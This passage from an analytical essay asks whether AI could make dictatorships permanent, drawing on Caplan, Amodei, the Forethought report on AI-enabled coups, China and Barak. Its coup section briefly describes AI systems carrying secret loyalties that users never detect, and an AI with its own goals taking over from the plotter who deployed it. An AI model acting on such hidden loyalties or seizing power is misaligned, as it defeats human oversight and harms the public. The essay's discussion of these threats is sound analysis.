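The calculation assumes that an official can find partners, and fear makes that harder. Stalin's purges killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals. Many of the victims were innocent, and nobody overthrew him. But the purges weakened the army, which fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939. A ruler who dismisses loyal generals by mistake may reduce his risk of a coup but increase his risk of losing a war.

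Prediction could also make loyalty cheaper to buy. A ruler who knew the least each general would accept could pay only that amount. But a general paid the minimum would have a reason to consider a better offer.

### Heirs and foreign rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian regimes last. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy after Mao's. He asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He answers that a totalitarian state needs heirs who believe in the system, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to either expose those heirs to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals.

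Predicting what an heir will do is hard even for someone who has known him since childhood. Franco oversaw Juan Carlos's education from the age of ten and named him his successor in 1969. Spain adopted a democratic constitution with the king's support in December 1978, just over three years after Franco's death. Mao purged Deng twice, but Deng still came to power. Research teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had little success predicting life outcomes six years ahead, so software that could predict how an heir would govern in twenty years seems a long way off.

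In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3 percent where parents control the screening and 10 percent where governments regulate it extensively.

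The overall figure has to be an average of the conditional ones, so Caplan cannot think a single world government is more than 20 percent likely, since 0.2 × 25 already gives the full 5 percent. He calls the estimate guesswork, and he has no data behind it. The large ratio between 25 and 0.1 percent is more informative, because it shows how much his forecast depends on foreign competition.

North Korea is the best evidence against giving AI such a large role in the argument that power could become permanent. The regime has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer and freer neighbour, and power has passed from father to son twice. It survived without advanced AI, though it had help from China and the way it held power left the country severely poor.

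### Machines in place of soldiers and workers

Some arguments that AI could make concentrated power permanent don't depend on predicting people's preferences. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why rulers ever shared power and concludes that they did so largely out of need. Governments wanted large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists came to depend on educated workers. If AI can fight and work, rulers will need the public less, and the public will have less to bargain with.

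This account leaves out revolutions because von Knebel studied transitions that rulers started or helped along. Rulers may also find it hard to take back rights once the original need has passed. Britain ended conscription around 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away the vote. But both still needed workers and taxpayers, so neither case shows what would happen if AI replaced them as well.

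Amodei worries about force as well as prediction. Besides surveillance, he fears swarms of autonomous drones, propaganda from AI companions that know a person for years, and an AI strategist that he compares to Bismarck. He argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks people could defend themselves with AI only if theirs were comparably powerful. And because each generation of AI helps build the next, whoever leads might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

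That last step is his least certain one, because rivals have so far stayed close, including the developers of open-weight models. But Amodei's argument does not require a single winner. Several evenly matched powers could each use AI to repress their own populations, which have no powerful AI of their own. The main remaining risk to their rule would be defeat abroad, and evenly matched powers might avoid fighting. His argument depends, however, on automated force that works without human cooperation. Without it, a government would still need people to act on his list of everyone who disagrees with it.

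*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how this could happen inside a democracy. It argues that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation and that AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a loyalty that their users never detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

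A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power for them, and cannot easily use people to check it at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has made it easier for the AI to take over. A dictator who automates his army has the same problem, and the army might also be secretly loyal to the engineer who built it. But rulers have always trusted generals they could not fully check, so this risk might not deter a ruler who already expects a coup.

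Automation and prediction are partly substitutes, because a ruler who automates more of the state has to predict the loyalty of fewer people. He still has to predict the loyalty of a small group of engineers and guards, and the calculation about wrongly dismissed officials applies most strongly to them.

### What China shows so far

Rory Truex worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution", but answers from Roberts and Jennifer Pan left him feeling better about the uncertainty. Pan noted that China already had mass surveillance and preventive repression before generative AI, so the new models might add less than people expect. Whoever controls the models could also cut off governments that import these tools. Roberts suggested that AI could do some of the work of the civic organizations that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government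 documents for evidence of corruption.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni et al., 2026) reports that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded rising numbers of protests even as digital control has deepened. The rise is evidence that control isn't total, but it is weaker evidence that the regime is fragile, because many of the protests concern unpaid wages, land seizures or local corruption, and a government can survive thousands of them. A slowing economy or better counting could also explain some of the rise.

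Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building its networks of officials and informants, while a government that lacks them can now buy parts of such a system ready-made. If Carrozza and colleagues are right, AI may do more to create new dictatorships than to make old ones permanent.

### Security agencies and firms in democracies

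Amodei worries about democratic governments second most, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He thinks that because AI tools need so few operators, governments could use them to get around the safeguards that keep a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning on its citizens. He suspects that the US Constitution would not stop the government from recording every public conversation. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. He wants new laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

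Critics are wary of his motives. The Decoder reported accusations that Anthropic stirs up fear to limit competition, and that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. These interests are a reason to check his proposals, especially his call to arm democracies with AI, but they do not make his description of the danger wrong.

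In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues collect cases in which democratic oversight failed. Dutch legislators learned about SyRI, a secret program that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud, only after leaks. Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police forces before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024. Barez and colleagues argue that governments use "security" as an exception to ordinary rules, and that companies reinforce this by treating their methods as trade secrets.

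Some of their own examples also show democracies correcting themselves. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020 because it violated people's privacy, and the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe dropped its plan to score families after public criticism. No court could have stopped the platform used to choose whom to detain in Xinjiang. But the democratic corrections came late and depended on leaks, judges and journalists, which a government bent on staying in power would attack first. In a study that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide toward autocracy avoided a breakdown. Even temporary surveillance can do harm if it helps an incumbent stay in power for the few years it takes to dismantle those checks.

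Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, write that AI gives "any faction with power" more control over government. In a working democracy, opponents who win an election gain that control. An incumbent who expects this has a reason to limit the tools or to keep opponents from ever winning.

### Barak's case for spreading AI's power by design

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that no single party should control AI, whether a government, a careful company or the AI itself. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he accepts that better AI takes ever more computing power, data and electricity, and worries that concentration could therefore be the "default path". He thinks people can still choose otherwise, as hobbyists did when they turned the computer from a corporate mainframe into a household machine.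 He also warns against using real dangers to justify taking away freedom. The Soviet spies of the McCarthy era and the terrorists the NSA faced were real, but in his view Americans later judged that they had given up too much freedom.

Barak disagrees with Amodei mostly about the remedy. Amodei would deny China advanced chips and let a coalition of democracies gain the lead, with strict limits on what they do at home. Barak doubts that centralized means can produce a decentralized future. Caplan made a similar point in a 2008 Econlib post, warning that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which he considers the greater danger.

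The weak point in Barak's case is how AI would spread. Personal computers spread because they became small and cheap, and he concedes that the best AI is becoming larger and more expensive. He does not explain what would make companies or governments give up an advantage, and he works for one of the companies that would have to. Wide access also gives more people dangerous abilities. His proposal is strongest for preference prediction, because estimating a city's opinion does not require the best model, and weakest for automated weapons, where the side with the second-best system may lose.

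### Observations that would change the odds

Succession is the least tested route. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, before its police bought most of their facial recognition, so nobody has seen what happens to the surveillance system in a contest over who controls it. Permanence would look more likely if power passed smoothly to an heir who changed nothing, and less likely if rival factions used the system against each other.

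The clearest warning would be a government that survived a mass uprising by using machines to suppress it after its soldiers had refused to shoot. This has not happened. In Iran in January 2026, for example, the soldiers obeyed. Another warning would be far fewer coup attempts in dictatorships that monitor their officials closely than in similar ones that do not. This would probably mean that prediction was helping rulers control insiders, although researchers would have to rule out the possibility that rulers who are already secure buy more software.

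Permanent concentrated power would look less likely if heavily equipped regimes keep falling to uprisings or plots, if rulers refuse to automate their armies because they fear whoever programs them, or if models that anyone can run stay close to the best. It would look more likely if the best models pull years ahead of those anyone can run, if governments come to depend little on their citizens' work and taxes, or if the number of independent countries shrinks.
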